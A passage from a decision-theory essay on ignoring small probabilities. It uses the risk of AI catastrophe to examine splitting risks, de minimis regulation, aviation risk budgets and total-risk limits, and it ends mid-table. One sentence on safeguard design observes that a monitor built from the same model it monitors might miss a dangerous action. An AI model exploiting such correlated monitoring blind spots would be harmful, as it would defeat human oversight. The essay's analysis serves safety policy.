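A pathway to AI catastrophe with a probability of 0.05% is exactly as unlikely to happen as a given ticket is to win the lottery. If the government knows that each of the hundred pathways won't happen, and that its list is complete, it seems to know that there will be no catastrophe. It has then treated a 95% chance of safety as a certainty. The mistake is easier to miss here because the conclusion doesn't contradict anything else the government knows.

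The decision rule still fails even if knowing each of several things doesn't mean knowing them all together. The probability that at least one pathway happens can't be greater than the sum of the pathways' separate probabilities. If the government gives each pathway a probability of zero because it knows that pathway won't happen, the probability that at least one happens must also be zero.

A more natural response is that we don't know a lottery ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. Knowledge would then require something besides high probability, which Smith's account of abnormality could supply. Any given ticket winning has abnormality of degree 0, so the agent can't rule out any of them, and the paradox doesn't arise. But if each pathway to AI catastrophe is abnormal enough to rule out, the agent can rule out all of them at once, as with the supports under the roof. This response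 also makes it harder to use knowledge against the St. Petersburg game, because a long run of tails is as much a matter of chance as a winning ticket.

How much we know may also depend on what is at stake. You may know what you had for breakfast and still refuse a bet in which you would win a penny if you were right and lose your house if you were wrong. If high stakes can take away knowledge, a government considering human extinction might not know that any given pathway won't happen, and it would have to count them all. But the mugger can also raise the stakes by promising more.

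Kaczmarek's rule in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* doesn't rely on knowledge. It lets agents ignore an outcome if it happens only on models of the world that together receive a tiny share of their credence (degree of belief). He contrasts a mugger who promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic with a warlord who will release life-saving medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Both outcomes are very unlikely, but only the snow fits our understanding of the world.

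Kaczmarek first considered ignoring possibilities whose average distance from our best understanding of the world, across rival theories, is large enough. He dropped this rule because of a case in which a homemade device would destroy the world if one theory of physics is true and do nothing if its rival is. Even if you think each theory is 50% likely, the rule might ignore the destruction of the world as too far-fetched on average, but you obviously shouldn't switch the device on. His final rule therefore takes into account the credence in each theory, unlike Smith's measure of abnormality.

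This protects against some kinds of splitting. If a mainstream model allows for an AI catastrophe, adding dates or coin tosses to the description can't make it outlandish, because the model allows for those too. But suppose each of the hundred pathways is possible only under its own theory of how advanced AI would behave, and each theory has a credence of 0.05%. Together, the theories have a credence of 5%, so "AI catastrophe" isn't outlandish. An agent who lists the pathways separately could still ignore every one, because each is possible under only one theory.

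### Poorly supported probabilities

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates two kinds of small probability. Some are known chances, like the chance of a particular number on a fair roulette wheel. Others mostly reflect ignorance. If you think an unfamiliar casino's wheel is equally likely to be fair or rigged to land on black every time, you should give red a probability of about 24%, even though the actual chance is about 47% if the wheel is fair and zero if it is rigged.

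Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, finds it easier to justify rounding down the second kind. With a ruler marked only in centimetres, you can't tell whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 cm wide. Similarly, your evidence may be too imprecise to distinguish a probability of 1 in 900 million from zero, and you may then be permitted to act as if it were zero. The threshold would depend on how precise the evidence is, which makes it less arbitrary than Buffon's or Monton's.

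The permission to round small probabilities down to zero has limits. If the only uncertainty about a missile is whether it would stop an asteroid, rounding down its chance of success seems reckless, because underestimating that chance would be far worse than overestimating it. Rounding down seems more reasonable when an action has many unlikely effects, some good and some bad. For example, a project meant to prevent an AI catastrophe might also hasten one, and Rethink Priorities warns against counting the first possibility while ignoring the second.

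This approach could also permit too much. If agents may use any probability that one of their hypotheses supports, then anyone with a little credence in a theory on which AI catastrophe is impossible could treat the whole 5% as zero. Rethink Priorities raises this problem in general terms but doesn't settle it. To avoid it, a defender would have to allow zero only when it is a reasonable estimate of the overall probability given the evidence.

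A well-supported probability sometimes stays well supported after someone splits it. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a drive to the grocery store with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident, divided into inches. If the drive is two miles long and every inch is equally dangerous, the chance of an accident in any given inch is about 1 in 13 billion, and the evidence for that number is as good as the evidence for the total. Adding fair coin tosses to a description also lowers its probability without weakening the evidence for it. Someone who rounds down only poorly supported probabilities can therefore avoid some of the splitting problems that the naive discounter faces.

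Pathways to AI catastrophe are different, because we usually know less about each pathway than about the total risk. Rethink Priorities notes that the same evidence becomes less specific as the differences between hypotheses get smaller. Suppose the evidence puts the total risk between 3% and 7%, but tells us so little about its distribution that each of the hundred pathways could have any probability from 0 to 0.5%. Zero is a reasonable estimate for each pathway on its own, but a government that rounds each one down to zero gets a total of zero, which its evidence rules out.

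The government can avoid this by choosing one complete set of probabilities instead of rounding each pathway separately. Rethink Priorities discusses such a view from the philosopher Sarah Moss, on which someone with imprecise beliefs acts by adopting one of the precise probability functions that fit them. The government could then give some pathways a probability of zero, but the probabilities of all hundred would still have to add up to at least 3%. Even at 3%, the safety programme would be worth about 97.5 and doing nothing 97, so the government would fund the programme whichever acceptable set it chose.

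But on Moss's view, people may adopt different functions in different contexts, even when their evidence hasn't changed. If the government considers a hundred cheap safeguards one at a time, each against a single pathway, it could each time adopt a function that gives that pathway a probability of zero. It would then reject every safeguard, even though it never believed the total risk was below 3%.

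## Setting a total risk first and sharing it out

A government could avoid rejecting safeguards one by one if it first decided how much total risk of AI catastrophe to allow and then gave each pathway, year or developer a share of that amount.

Let T be the limit on the total risk. Divide it into shares s₁, s₂, ... sₙ that add up to no more than T, and require each part of the risk to keep its probability p within its own share. Then

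P(at least one part happens) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + ... + pₙ ≤ s₁ + s₂ + ... + sₙ ≤ T.

The first step holds even if the parts overlap or depend on one another, since overlap can only make the sum too high. Splitting a part into ten pieces gains nothing, because its share must be split among them, whereas under a discounting threshold each piece would get the full allowance.

A small risk that stays within its share still uses up some of the total, so the government has accepted the risk without ignoring it. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, illustrate the difference with a medicine. We may accept a high risk of side effects if the expected benefit is large enough, but that doesn't make the risk negligible. Someone who ignores a risk leaves it out of the whole deliberation, including the analysis before the decision.

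### De minimis rules in regulation

Regulators often use thresholds for single risks. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, defines a de minimis test as any step in a decision procedure that asks whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold and lets the answer affect the choice. He gives several examples from US agencies:

| Agency and subject | Whose risk | Threshold |
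|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency, air pollutants | The most exposed person | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of cancer over a lifetime |
| Food and Drug Administration, some food additives | A consumer who eats more than 90% of people do | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of cancer over a lifetime |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration, workplace carcinogens | A worker exposed for a whole career | Well below a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer over a lifetime |
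| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reactor accidents | An average person living near a plant | 1 in 2,000,000 chance of prompt death per year |

The agency uses the number for air pollutants to decide when to consider stricter standards, and the number for workplaces to decide when to leave a substance alone. Both apply to the risk to one person, usually from one source, so a large total risk can pass if it comes from many sources or falls on many people.

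The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* discusses how risks from many sources add up. A person may meet the same pesticide in water, air and food, but one or two of these routes will probably dominate, so the total risk is unlikely to be more than several times the risk from the largest. Exposure to many different substances is more worrying. Knowing that no chemical in the drinking water carries an annual cancer risk above 1 in 10 million would be little comfort if there were hundreds of such chemicals. If 300 chemicals each carried that risk, someone who drank the water for 70 years would have about a 0.2% chance of getting cancer from it, although each chemical would contribute only 7 in a million.

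According to the National Academies, the levels people have proposed for radiation are typically higher than those for food additives because there are far fewer sources of radiation. This is a rough way of sharing out a total risk, since each source's allowance shrinks as the expected number of sources rises.

Some thresholds prevent people from splitting a risk by severity but not by time. Engineers often design flood defences for the "100-year flood", which Adler describes as the flood with a 1% annual exceedance probability. That probability covers every flood of at least that size, so listing floods of different heights separately can't bring the risk below the threshold. Stochastic discounting also uses cumulative probabilities. But a 1% annual chance becomes about 26% over thirty years if the years are independent, so the choice of period still matters.

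Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, expected de minimis rules to be beneficial or harmless in most cases, but warned that the actual threshold sometimes differs greatly from the nominal one. Suppose an agency exempts any product that adds less than 1 in a million to a person's lifetime risk of death. If it exempts forty products a year for fifty years, someone exposed to all of them could face an added risk of almost 0.2%, nearly 2,000 times the nominal threshold, even though each exemption looked reasonable on its own. Mumpower therefore recommends judging a rule by the portfolio of risks that builds up as regulators apply it.

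### Many people, each at little risk

A risk can also look negligible because it is spread over many people. Suppose a chemical gives each of five million people an independent 1 in a million chance of dying. No individual has much reason to worry, but we should expect about five deaths, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. If these people live in a thousand towns of equal size, each town has about a 0.5% chance of a death. If every town council ignores any chance of a death below 1%, they will all allow the chemical.

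Lundgren and Stefánsson use the same kind of case to set up a dilemma. They first argue that no single threshold can suit every context. A lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion per person sounds negligible, but in a population of 10^20 it would kill about 100 million people. The threshold therefore has to depend on how many people are exposed, so the same chemical can pose a negligible risk to each town but a serious risk to the country.

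If regulators apply the rule locally, they can allow a nearly certain death. Lundgren and Stefánsson think this defeats the purpose of a de minimis rule, which is to let people disregard risks that almost certainly won't make a difference. If regulators apply it globally, to the whole population over time, they need to know far more than they can. Someone assessing a new chemical would have to consider its long-run effects together with those of chemicals not yet introduced. Even a perfectly rational regulator might not manage this, since the future may not be fully determined. And if regulators can use the rule at either level, its recommendations are contradictory.

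A threshold for expected harm instead of probability has the same problem. In the example, five expected deaths become 0.005 per town.

Tying the threshold to what science can detect doesn't help either. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which three substances each raise the probability of death by half a percentage point. For the first, the background risk is close to zero, so doctors can identify the victims. For the second, it is 1%, so they can see that there are extra deaths but can't tell which ones the substance caused. For the third, it is 10%, so they can't distinguish the extra deaths from random variation. A rule that ignores undetectable harm would disregard only the third substance, though all three are equally dangerous. Another proposal is to ignore a human-made risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind, but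 AI catastrophe has no natural rate to compare it with.

Extinction is unusual because measuring the risk per person doesn't make it smaller. If there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, each person alive at the time has a 5% chance of being killed. A regulator who considered individual risk would therefore count the full 5%, unless someone had already divided it by developer, year or pathway.

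### How aviation shares out its risk

Aviation has the best-known example of a shared limit. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator on showing that aircraft systems are safe, recounts how British regulators worked it out for Concorde in the 1960s:

1. They put the probability of a severe accident at about 1 in a million (10^-6) per flight hour.
2. They estimated that problems with the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these accidents, and so limited the total risk from system failures to 1 in 10 million (10^-7) per flight hour.
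3. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning ways in which its systems could fail catastrophically. Dividing the limit equally gave each condition 1 in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour.

A hundred conditions at 10^-9 each add up to 10^-7, but nobody had counted a hundred conditions. The regulators assumed that number because analysing every hazard to check the total would have been too much work. Older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, calls the number arbitrary and explains that nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total until someone has analysed all its systems together.

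If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each at its limit of 10^-9, the total could reach 10^-6. That is ten times the intended limit and as high as the original estimate for severe accidents from all causes. To keep the total at 10^-7, regulators would have to reduce each share to 10^-10. If they kept 10^-9 and stopped counting conditions, the share would become an ordinary threshold.

The same problem appears over the life of a fleet. Under the FAA guidance, a catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the operational life of all airplanes of that type. Suppose a thousand airplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, or 90 million hours. A condition at its limit of 10^-9 per hour has about a 9% chance of ever occurring, so it is reasonable not to expect it. But a hundred such conditions would produce about nine catastrophic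 failures on average.

Real aircraft won't necessarily fail at the rates these limits allow, and the FAA stresses that its figures are not accident-rate goals. Meeting the number isn't enough if experience shows that a failure can happen. The FAA keeps the figures because aircraft designed under them have had an acceptable safety record, though that record also reflects the other rules they had to satisfy.

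One of the FAA's methods prevents engineers from splitting a condition by cause. Engineers list every minimal combination of failures that would produce the condition, then compare the sum of the probabilities with 10^-9. In the FAA's worked example, the probabilities of seven combinations add up to about 2.2 × 10^-9 for a flight of two and a half hours, or 0.9 × 10^-9 per flight hour. The most likely combination contributes less than half of the total, so checking each one separately would make the system look safer than it is.

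The same example includes a stricter check for hidden faults, which can go unnoticed for several flights. Engineers assume that the hidden fault has already occurred and add up the rates of all single failures that would then be catastrophic. One component fails at a rate of 10^-5 per flight hour, which would just meet the limit by itself, but it doesn't pass because the total also includes another component that fails at twice that rate.

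This deals with splitting by cause, but someone still has to decide where one condition ends and another begins. A manufacturer with a condition at 5 × 10^-9 could try to describe it as five separate conditions at 10^-9 each. A regulator would notice this only by tracking the total or requiring a fixed way of classifying conditions.

### When failures share a cause

Adding the probabilities of the conditions still gives an upper limit on the total risk when they share a cause. But a shared cause can make the estimate for a single condition far too low, because engineers often get very small numbers by multiplying. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, each with a 10^-5 chance of failing in a given hour, and losing both would be catastrophic. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10, well within the limit. But if 1% of each channel's failures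 come from a loss of power that disables both, the chance is about 10^-7, which is a thousand times higher and uses up the allowance for the whole aircraft.

For this reason, the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show they are independent, and it allows no single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Its examples of shared causes include contamination by fluids, a sensor that supplies several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance.

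As a narrow exception, engineers may leave out failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would say won't happen, but they may not use probabilities to decide which failures qualify. This is close to Martin Smith's proposal to ignore what is abnormal instead of what is improbable, but aviation regulators use this approach only for a few exceptional cases and limit everything else by other means.

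### Whether an allotted limit answers the dilemma

A limit on the total risk to everyone exposed would stop the thousand towns from allowing the chemical. If the country accepts at most a 1% chance that the chemical kills anybody, each town's share is 0.001%. The actual risk in each town is about 500 times that, so no council could approve the chemical on the grounds that the risk to its own residents is small.

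An allotted limit also requires less knowledge of the future. Instead of predicting how many chemicals companies will introduce, a regulator can record how much of the total each approval uses and stop when none is left. However, the regulator has to assess even the smallest risks to record them, which gives up much of the convenience of a de minimis rule. Older products may also use up the total before a more useful one is proposed. Holding some of the total in reserve would help, but choosing how much requires a guess about the future, much like the assumption of a hundred failure conditions.

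A limit with no end date is also hard to divide over time. A share of 0.001% a year uses up 0.1% in a century and about 1% in a thousand years, and any constant yearly share will eventually add up to more than any fixed total. A government could stay within the total by giving half of it to this century, a quarter to the next, an eighth to the one after and so on, but later generations would then have to meet ever stricter standards merely because they were born later.

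Lundgren and Stefánsson leave aside the separate literature on which risks to accept, so their dilemma isn't aimed at a limit on total risk. They reject treating risks below a threshold as categorically different from other risks. A regulator could still make that mistake with a total limit, for instance by refusing a free precaution because the total was already low enough. To avoid this, the regulator would have to keep weighing costs and benefits even when the total is below the limit.

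Somebody also has to choose the total, and the National Academies quote John Gibbons on why this is hard. If every hazard had a level of exposure that did no harm, regulators could keep people below it. Once they assume that no such level exists, they have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Sharing out the total can make hundreds of decisions consistent with that judgement, but it can't show that the judgement was right.

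### A limit for AI catastrophe

Suppose a government limits the total risk of AI catastrophe this century to 0.1%, the figure we have been using as a discounting threshold. The assumed risk of 5% is fifty times that limit. The table splits both the risk and the limit equally among pieces assumed to be mutually exclusive, with slight rounding.

| Division | Pieces | Risk of each piece | Share of each piece | Naive discounter | Allotted limit |
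|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | counts it | exceeded 50 times over |
| By pathway | 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | ignores all | exceeded 50 times over |
| By developer and year | 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10 million | ignores all | exceeded 50 times over |
| By pathway, developer and year | 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1 billion | ignores all | exceeded 50 times over |

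If the pieces were unequal, some might stay within their shares. But as long as the total was above 0.1%, at least one piece would exceed its share.

Separate assessments of different threats need a shared limit for the same reason. Suppose each of our hundred developers assesses biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research separately and accepts each threat if its risk of causing a catastrophe this century is below 0.1%. A developer could pass all four assessments with a total risk of nearly 0.4%. If all hundred did so and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 33%. Dividing a 0.1% limit for the whole industry equally would allow each threat at each developer a risk of 1 in 400,000.

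Equal shares are simple but probably wasteful. If a developer can cheaply reduce its risk of enabling a biological attack, but reducing its risk of losing control of its systems is very expensive, it makes sense to give the first risk a smaller share and the second a larger one. The limit still holds as long as the shares add up to no more than 0.1%.

The overseer would also have to watch how developers obtained their shares. The AI company in the earlier example had a 0.3% risk and divided itself into four subsidiaries to get below the threshold. If the subsidiaries had to divide the parent's share, this would achieve nothing. But if every registered company received an equal share, the company would get four shares instead of one, and its competitors' shares would shrink. Similarly, a limit for each *model* would give a developer that released five models five times the allowance of a developer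 that released one.

The greatest difficulty is measuring the risks. Aircraft engineers have failure rates for many components, but the FAA generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable. It also considers it infeasible to estimate how likely crews or maintenance workers are to make mistakes. Many pathways to AI catastrophe depend on what people decide to do with a system, or on how a new kind of system will behave. It is hard to see how a developer could show that its risk in one year was below 1 in 10 million.

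The result would then depend on who had the burden of proof. Few developers could operate if they had to show that they were within their shares, but few would have to stop if the government had to show that they weren't. Either rule could affect the actual risk more than changing the total from 0.1% to 0.2%.

When regulators can't estimate a probability, they can require particular design features or reliability tests instead. The FAA does this for emergency evacuation equipment, which it exempts from its general failure analysis because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the relevant probabilities. An AI regulator could require that no single failed safeguard could lead to a catastrophe, and count two safeguards as one unless the developer showed that they were independent. For example, a monitoring system built from the same model it monitors might miss a dangerous action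 because of the same flaw that caused it.

Even with perfect measurements, the government could not use a limit to choose between options that all exceed it. The safety programme from our first example reduces the risk from 5% to 2.5%, which is still twenty-five times the limit. Expected utility favours the programme, but a rule that only separates acceptable risks from unacceptable ones rejects both options. A limit on AI risk alone can also rule out an option that makes people safer overall. If deploying a system would add 0.2 percentage points to the risk of AI catastrophe but cut the risk of extinction in a pandemic by 1 point, deployment would break the 0.1% limit while making extinction less likely.

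## Whether partition dependence discredits discounting

A limit on total risk is an alternative to discounting. Given the trouble that discounters have with pathways, years and developers, someone might conclude that we need some such alternative, because no rule that ignores small probabilities can be rational. The argument would run as follows:

1. A rational rule does not change its verdict when someone divides the same possibilities differently.
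2. Every discounting rule does.
3. So no discounting rule is rational.

Barrington nearly makes this argument when he calls discounting "inescapably partition-sensitive". He argues that since someone can always divide a risk into more pieces, a discounter could permit an act no matter how likely it was to do harm.

The first premise has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading covers different descriptions of one decision, such as replacing "AI catastrophe" with a list of a hundred pathways. The strong reading also covers dividing a policy into yearly decisions or an industry's risk among its developers.

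### Redescribing one decision

The weak reading is hard to reject. A government might know that "catastrophe" and the adviser's list describe the same risk, yet naive discounting would lead it to opposite conclusions about the safety programme depending on which description it used. None of the proposed ways to pick out one description as correct worked very well.

But on this reading the second premise is false. Tail discounting ignores a fixed share of probability at each end of the ranking of outcomes, and it counted the 5% risk as 4.91% with or without the list. The premise is about every discounting rule, so one exception refutes it.

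Barrington could reply that he defines discounting as ignoring *states* whose probability is below a threshold, which tail discounters don't do. With that definition, the second premise is true, but the conclusion no longer covers everyone who wants to ignore small probabilities.

Barrington (2022), in *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion*, also describes a possible exception. In his example, an agent cares above all about the chance of a life good enough to count as great, and ignores any state with a probability below one in a million. There are a million states, each very slightly less probable than that, in which one prospect leads to a horrible life and the other to a wonderful one. Together these states have a probability of about 99.9%, but the agent ignores each of them. The agent therefore chooses the prospect that almost certainly leads to a horrible life,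 because only that prospect offers any chance of a great life in the remaining states.

In a footnote, Barrington says that a rule based on the total probability of a great life would avoid this result. He doubts that such a rule could still ignore chances that really are tiny, though he grants that someone might work out the details. Tail discounting seems to be one way to do this. With the same threshold, it removes a millionth of the probability from each of the best and worst ends, so nearly all of the heaven and the hell still counts.

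Other repairs do fail as Barrington expects. Lee-Stronach, for example, compares each state's probability with that of the most probable state. Suppose a government ignores any state less than 0.1% as probable as the most probable one. If the safe future has a probability of 95% and each of the hundred pathways has a probability of 0.05%, each pathway is about 0.053% as probable as the safe future, so the government ignores them all. If someone divides the safe future into two equally likely versions, each pathway becomes about 0.105% as probable as either version, and all hundred count. Dividing every pathway in two as well makes the government ignore them again.

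### Dividing a policy into several decisions

On the strong reading, tail discounters do break the rule, because they would reject a century of continuous AI development as a single plan but could approve each year of it separately. The question is whether this is irrational.

In the safety test example, the government would shut the system down after a warning, but beforehand it preferred a policy of ignoring warnings. The strong premise rules out that combination. But each policy mixes one of the two responses with the same future in which there is no warning, so the premise requires exactly what Independence requires. The yearly decisions have a similar structure, since next January's choice arises only if nothing goes wrong this year.

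Tail discounters already reject Independence, so an opponent who uses the strong premise against them assumes something they deny. Kosonen lists Independence among four axioms that together entail expected utility theory. The others are Completeness (the agent can compare any two prospects), Transitivity, and Continuity, which roughly says that no prospect is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. Anyone who discounts must violate at least one of the four. If the first premise includes all four, the argument shows little more than that discounters don't maximize expected utility.

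An opponent of discounting can still give reasons for Independence, and the money pump is a good one. But the case against discounting then rests on the money pump, and partition dependence adds little to it.

Extending the premise to groups causes a different problem, because expected utility maximizers would fail it too. Suppose two governments with the same values face a disaster that they can prevent only if both sign a treaty, and signing has a small downside. If each is sure that the other won't sign, each maximizes expected utility by refusing, and the disaster happens. Signing is obviously better when their choices are assessed together. Discounters do have an additional problem, because the two governments would sign if each expected the other to, while the state discounters with the asteroid defences refused to launch whatever they expected the others to do.

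The strong argument shows that tail discounting is incomplete, because a discounter also has to say which decisions to assess together, and nobody has found a convincing way to do that. It does not prove that the rule is irrational.

### Insensitivity below the threshold

Barrington makes two other objections to discounting that don't depend on partitions. The first is that discounters are insensitive to differences in probability among the states they ignore.

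He imagines a clinician who may ignore risks below 1 in 500,000. The ordinary vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Mixing in a chemical turns it bright pink and makes it a hundred times as deadly. The pink vaccine's risk is 1 in a million, which is still below the threshold, so the clinician ignores both risks and has no preference between the vaccines.

Tail discounters can avoid this result because they break ties by undiscounted expected utility, which favours the ordinary vaccine. But if the pink vaccine has any advantage, such as stinging a little less, there is no tie to break and they choose it. Similarly, suppose one AI system has a 0.0005% chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise leads to a future worth 100, while another has a 0.05% chance and otherwise leads to a future worth 100.01. If there are no other risks, a tail discounter with a threshold of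 0.1% chooses the second, although it is a hundred times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

If other risks at least as bad already fill the tail, the discounter counts nearly the whole difference between the two systems. The baseline version, which ranks changes instead of final outcomes, would still ignore that difference.

Barrington's second charge is that discounters are insensitive to how bad the ignored possibilities are. A surgeon must choose between two brain implants for a patient with severe depression. Depending on the patient's genes, which the surgeon can't determine, either the first implant or the second will cure her, with a probability of 49.9% each. Whichever implant the surgeon chooses, there is also a 0.2% chance that it will malfunction and paralyse her, in which case the first would leave her depressed but the second would cure her depression. The second is clearly better,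 yet a surgeon who ignores the malfunction has no reason to choose it. A principle of dominance doesn't help, because each implant does better than the other for some genes.

In Barrington's version, the surgeon has an absolute duty not to harm patients, and Barrington represents this duty by giving paralysis infinite disvalue. Ordinary expected utility then can't rank one implant above the other either. If paralysis instead has a very large but finite disvalue, a tail discounter's tie-breaker selects the second implant.

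A harder example is a car that would set off all the world's nuclear weapons if it hit somebody. Barrington thinks there should be some probability of hitting a person at which driving an ordinary car is acceptable but driving this one isn't. There is no such probability for a discounter with absolute duties, because the duty forbids driving either car above the threshold and permits driving either below it. Tail discounters without absolute duties can distinguish the cars above the threshold, since they weigh the part of the risk outside the tail by how much harm it would do. Below the threshold, though, they ignore the risk from both cars, so they would drive the nuclear one for any small advantage, such as slightly more comfortable seats.

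This charge seems right, and tail discounting only weakens it. Discounters may reply that ignoring a possibility means not caring about such differences. But most people who ignore the chance of hitting a pedestrian on the way to work probably do so because the harm is limited as well as unlikely. They would stop ignoring it if the accident would kill everyone, which is the kind of harm at issue with AI.

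### Vague, personal and optional thresholds

Some defenders think critics take the threshold too literally. Barrett proposes that it is vague, like the boundary between bald and not bald. Some probabilities are clearly negligible and others clearly aren't, but no exact point separates them. This is a good answer to people who find it ridiculous to draw the line at exactly 1 in 144,768.

A vague threshold doesn't prevent splitting. Suppose probabilities above 0.1% clearly count, those below 0.01% clearly don't, and the status of the rest is unclear. If someone divides the 5% risk into a thousand equally likely pathways, each has a probability of 0.005% and is clearly negligible. Vagueness may not even help in cases that depend on a tiny difference near the boundary. Barrington points out that on theories of vagueness that keep classical logic, there is definitely some number of hairs at which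 baldness ends, although no particular number is definitely the one. Similarly, there would definitely be two almost equal probabilities where the discounter ignores the smaller but not the larger.

Monton's suggestion that the threshold is subjective doesn't solve this problem either. If the risk is divided into enough pathways, two people with different thresholds will both ignore it, although the number of pathways required will differ.

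Nicholas Smith's weaker claim is that rationality merely permits discounting. If the government may ignore the pathways on the adviser's list but doesn't have to, the two descriptions no longer lead to contradictory requirements, and the government may either fund the programme or refuse. But the naive rule then permits far too much, because with a long enough list, a government could permissibly ignore a 99% chance of extinction.

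### Discounting as a shortcut

Discounters could also stop claiming that ignoring small probabilities is part of ideal rationality, and defend the practice as a way for busy people to save effort. Adler thinks this is the only promising defence of the thresholds that regulators use.

He first explains why an ideal decision-maker who wanted to maximize expected welfare would have no use for them. For any outcome O, the expected welfare of a policy is

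P(O) × (expected welfare if O happens) + (1 − P(O)) × (expected welfare if it doesn't).

As O becomes less probable, its weight in this formula shrinks smoothly, without suddenly dropping to zero. A rule that ignored O below some threshold might give nearly the same answers, but someone who could do the full calculation instantly and without effort would have no reason to use it.

Regulators can't do the full calculation. An analyst studying a toxic chemical could draw infinitely many curves relating the dose to the harm, and has to leave most of them out. Ignoring the improbable ones is a reasonable way to start. Adler says a shortcut like this must save enough effort and stay close enough to what a fuller analysis would recommend. Saving effort isn't sufficient by itself, since flipping a coin would save even more.

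He also describes how a shortcut can fail the second condition. The estimate can be badly wrong if the ignored outcomes have a substantial combined probability and tend to be much better or worse than the remaining ones. Leaving out unusual dose curves changes the estimate little if, on average, they predict about as many deaths as the usual ones. The hundred pathways to AI catastrophe have both features, since their combined probability is 5% and each is far worse than the safe future.

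When people ignore small risks to save time, partition dependence is a limitation they can work around. An accountant who rounds each of a hundred 40-cent expenses to the nearest dollar will report a total of zero instead of $40. The accountant should have added the expenses before rounding, but the mistake doesn't show that rounding is irrational. People who ignore small risks can likewise add them up first, which takes a minute or so for a list of a hundred pathways.

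Adler thinks decision theory currently has no workable method for telling justified shortcuts from unjustified ones. He notes that using the full calculation to decide whether to take a shortcut would take more effort than simply doing the calculation. But for a decision about human extinction, a crude shortcut saves so little effort compared with the error it could introduce that the case for it looks weak.

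### The costs of every alternative

Even if discounting has serious faults, it may be no worse than its rivals. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- *Recklessness.* This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- *Timidity.* However strictly we define a "slight" decrease in probability, there is some payoff whose probability we shouldn't slightly decrease for the sake of any larger payoff, no matter how large.
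- *Non-transitivity.* A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof generalizes the devil's trades. If timidity is false, some larger payoff can always make up for a slight decrease in probability, and a finite number of such decreases can reduce certainty to any positive probability. If betterness is also transitive, the final long shot is better than the sure payoff, so recklessness is true.

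Tail discounting is timid. With a threshold of 0.1%, a 0.11% chance of one extra year of life has some value, because a small part of that chance lies outside the tail. A 0.1% chance of any number of extra years falls entirely inside the tail, so it counts only as a tie-breaker. Timidity about bad outcomes led the tail discounter to prefer a 0.09% risk of extinction to a 0.11% risk of a minor setback.

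Barrett thinks a vague threshold makes timidity much easier to accept. A discounter can agree that a big enough prize always makes up for a slightly lower chance, as long as both probabilities clearly count. The devil's argument then depends on the claim that a slight decrease never turns a probability that counts into a negligible one. This is like arguing that a single grain of sand is a heap because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. We know that such arguments fail, even if philosophers disagree about why.

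Putting a ceiling on utility also leads to timidity, and Barrett thinks the results can be worse than those of fanaticism. Suppose you are almost certain that the world contains 10 billion happy lives, but there is a 10^-18 chance that you are the only person in it. One option adds 10^60 happy lives if the 10 billion exist. Another adds one happy life if you are alone. If 10 billion lives already bring utility close enough to the ceiling, the second option has higher expected utility, although it almost certainly does nothing and would do little even if it worked.

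### Trouble for people who never discount

Fanatics avoid timidity, but they have consistency problems of their own. The philosophers Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs described one in 2021, and Barrett retells it with two versions of the St. Petersburg game. Minus is the usual game, with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. Plus uses a separate coin and pays a dollar more at every stage. Given a few widely accepted assumptions, someone who values money without limit and accepts fanaticism has to prefer Minus to any finite sum.

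Suppose you hold Minus. Plus is better, since it offers the same chances of slightly larger prizes, so you pay a small fee to switch. The coin for Plus is then flipped, and you learn that you have won, say, $9. You prefer Minus to $9, so you pay to switch back. You would have paid any finite fee to do this, whatever you had won, because every possible prize is finite. You are certain to end up holding Minus again, having paid both fees.

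A tail discounter with a threshold of 0.1% values the original game at about $10, because the rule cuts off its largest prizes. Someone who valued Minus at $10 would keep a $33 win from Plus, so this trap doesn't work on them. A ceiling on utility can also prevent the trap. Kosonen also argues that the standard axioms for expected utility theory require utility to have a ceiling, so a fanatic with unlimited utilities can't appeal to those axioms against discounters.

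Barrett considers the fanatic's money pump worse than the discounter's because its losses can be as large as you like. But the fanatic's pump requires a game with infinitely many possible prizes, so the two seem closer to equally bad than he suggests.

He makes a similar reply to the complaint that moderate theories, meaning those that reject fanaticism, let irrelevant facts affect our choices. We might expect that adding the same background prospect to two options would never change which is better. If value is unlimited, moderates can't accept this principle together with stochastic dominance, which says that better chances of better results make a better prospect. But Russell showed that fanatics can't accept both either. In Barrett's adaptation of his example, a pointer is equally likely to stop on the left or the right. On the left, a prospect called Leftie saves two lives and another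 called Rightie saves four, eight, sixteen or more, depending on a series of coin flips. On the right, they swap. Each offers the same chances of the same results, so they should be equally good. Adding Leftie to both gives these totals:

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftie + Leftie | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | … |
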